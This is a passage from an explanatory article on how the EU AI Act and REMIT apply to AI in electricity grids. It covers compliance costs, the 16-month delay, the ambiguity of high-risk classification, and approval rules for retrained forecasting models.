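Companies object that the rules are expensive, and EU legislators partly agree. In the amendment, they acknowledge that late standards and missing national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. Bayern Innovativ reports that applying the duties in August 2026 would have risked disproportionate costs, but gives no figure.

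The 16-month delay addresses the complaint about timing but leaves the duties in place. The amendment also allows smaller companies to use a simplified form for their technical documents. Defenders of the rules can also argue that a grid operator needs most of these records anyway, because it can't investigate a bad switch without them. This argument is stronger for logs and tests than for the paperwork that proves compliance.

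The complaint about vagueness is well founded, because a supplier could reasonably describe the same product to fit either of two draft examples from the European Commission. In the first, AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it monitors critical functions and supports decisions about them. In the second, the AI detects anomalies for a human operator to check, and it is not high-risk.

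The European Commission can improve the examples in its final guidelines, but it notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Until the Court does so, a cautious company may treat a borderline tool as high-risk and pay to meet requirements that don't apply to it, while a less cautious competitor avoids that expense.

Willis and Parker make a similar complaint about REMIT. They find it confusing that ACER includes third-party algorithms of any complexity, because the legal definition depends on what a program does, not on who wrote it. They also expect regulators' first investigations to be hesitant and prone to error. But they read Article 5a as requiring controls in proportion to the risk, so the owner of one small battery should need simpler systems than a high-frequency trader.

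Strict rules may also slow useful changes. If every retraining requires a new approval, a company may keep using an outdated forecasting model longer than it should. The AI Act's exemption for systems already in use adds to this problem, because improving an old controller's design may bring it under the Act.

Regulators have reasons to accept some delay, since utilities often recover their costs from customers who can't choose another grid and who also bear the consequences of a blackout. Ann Rendahl, president of the US association of state utility regulators, told T&D World that shared practices such as SAFERai.power's can support innovation while maintaining public confidence.

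The delay would be easier to justify if the rules distinguished between kinds of updates. An operator could install a retrained forecasting model after automatic tests but require a full review before a new switching policy controls any lines. The AI Act already allows providers to plan some changes in advance and include them in the original assessment. This provision could cover routine retraining within tested limits if the provider can describe those limits before the system enters service.
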